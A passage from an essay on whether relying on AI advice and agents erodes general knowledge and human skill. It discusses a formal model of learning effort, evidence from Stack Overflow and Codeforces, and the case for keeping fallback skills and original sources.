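- People choose how much effort to make for their own benefit. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect that choice.
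- AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations, but adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Good advice from AI therefore makes people put in less effort, which leaves the next generation with less general knowledge. Knowledge of one's own situation is useful only when combined with general knowledge, so with less general knowledge, effort brings a smaller reward and people reduce it further.

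The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's best estimate. Each period, people's effort adds an amount A to the precision, and then change in the world adds an amount D to the variance. In the next period the precision is

1 / (D + 1 / (X + A)).

Suppose D is 0.1, X is 5 and effort adds A = 5. The next value of X is 1 / (0.1 + 1/10) = 5, so new learning exactly makes up for what goes out of date. If AI halves people's effort, A falls to 2.5 and X drops to about 4.3. If effort stayed at that level, X would eventually settle near 3.9. But effort falls further as X falls, so the outcome depends on how strongly people respond to the drop in X.

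In the model, effort e lowers a person's utility by e<sup>α</sup> / α, so a lower α means people change their effort more when the reward changes. General knowledge can fall to zero only if α is below 1.25. At such values, when effort is already low, halving the reward for learning would cut effort to less than a sixteenth. If people respond less strongly than that, knowledge may decline, but it settles above zero.

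If they do respond that strongly, the community can end up in either of two lasting states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into the second. Above a certain accuracy, only the second state can last, and the community ends up there however much general knowledge it had at the start.

A response of that size seems extreme for most kinds of learning, since people also learn out of curiosity or because a school or employer makes them. So total collapse looks unlikely. The milder prediction, that general knowledge will decline, depends on the assumption that people produce it as a by-product of solving their own problems. That is roughly true of an online forum where programmers answer one another's questions, but much less true of a university or a statistics office, which pays people to produce general knowledge regardless of what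 AI tells individuals.

The model's worst outcome also depends on the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In one extension of the model, AI produces some new general knowledge without human effort, and the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. AI systems have already produced new mathematics, and if they can do the same in other subjects, that level might not be very low.

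There is some evidence for the decline. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer questions, because people now ask AI instead. They also cite a study that found people read and write less on Wikipedia where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But fewer questions needn't mean less new knowledge if most of the questions no longer posted already had good answers.

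Acemoglu and colleagues show that people could be better off in the long run if AI advice were deliberately less accurate, because they would keep learning. A regulator would find this hard to do well, since it would have to know how people in each field respond to rewards, and defend giving a patient worse advice today for the sake of other patients later. The model also supports the simpler policy of making it easier for people to share what they learn. This always helps, because each person's effort then adds more to what everyone knows.

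### The case for letting machines do the work

People have handed mental work to tools before, usually without regret. An engineer who uses a calculator may get slow at long division, but she has more time to think about the bridge she is designing. People who own reference books don't have to memorise dates. Programmers may be making a similar trade now, since *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* describes engineers as getting better at designing software and directing AI agents.

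The comparison is good for some tasks. A calculator is almost never wrong within its range, and a user can often catch a typing error with a rough estimate. 412 × 38 must be about 400 × 40, or 16,000, so 1,565.6 has its decimal point in the wrong place. No such estimate would have exposed the agent that misread "All but three of the city's 40 stations". Calculators would also still work if everyone forgot how to multiply by hand, and multiplication doesn't go out of date. An agent that summarises medical research needs people to keep doing the research, and some of them to notice when it is wrong.

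Reference books are a closer comparison, because they go out of date and contain errors. Readers could stop memorising their contents because editors kept checking them. An owner who never reads his agent's wiki has stopped both memorising and checking its contents.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains why the available evidence can't settle the dispute. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but on a far smaller scale than real AI use. AI companies' records cover that use on a large scale but show only what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

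*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It identified a pattern, or "signature", in their practice records. A stronger signature went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI. Among some who reached one of these competitions after AI became common, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature tended to do better there.

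The study's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and a contest without AI selects the second group. But the elite competitors may simply have been more talented or determined, so the records can't show what AI would do for an average user who copied their habits.

Better evidence would come from employers or schools that chose at random who got AI first and then, over several years, tested how well everyone worked without it. The tests should include finding mistakes in AI's work, since that is the skill people will still need. The studies should also record how people spent the time they saved. If those with AI found as many mistakes as the others and had also learned something else, the calculator comparison would look right. If they found fewer, and the gap was widest among beginners, employers would have good reason to keep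 some work for people to do without AI.

### What a fallback needs

Anyone who stops checking a system should have a fallback for when it fails. A fallback that is still written into a plan can disappear in practice without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Suppose 20 people in an office can do a job without AI, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements learn to do it only with AI. After ten years about seven of the 20 are left, and after twenty years only two or three. Nothing goes wrong in the meantime, so the office may not notice the loss until it needs those people.

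Those people also need the original sources. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a system that ran on floppy disks and also had faults. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first exposed the problem, the Post Office had no information on the system. Campaigners and people who came forward had to piece the details together. In March 2026, the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. Beamish said that the person in one case going before the court had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

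The owner of an agent-maintained wiki can avoid this fairly easily by keeping every source document, and every old version of each page, somewhere the agent can't change them. Public collections such as the proposed knowledge sanctuaries could do the same for material that many people need. But sources are of little use if no one can understand them any more, which specialists in finite simple groups fear will happen to their proof.

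People keep that ability by using it. A team that worked without AI one day in every twenty would spend 5 percent of its time on practice, plus whatever it lost by working more slowly. Practice improves the fallback and makes people more likely to notice that they need it. In the earlier example, people with a good fallback were still exposed to 91 percent of a loss because they noticed only one error in ten. If practice raised that to one in two, their exposure would fall to 55 percent.

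A practice day with the wiki switched off shows whether people can manage without it, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer, because everyone knows it is off. To test that, the owner could put a few false entries in a test copy, give it to the team for a day's work, and count how many they report.
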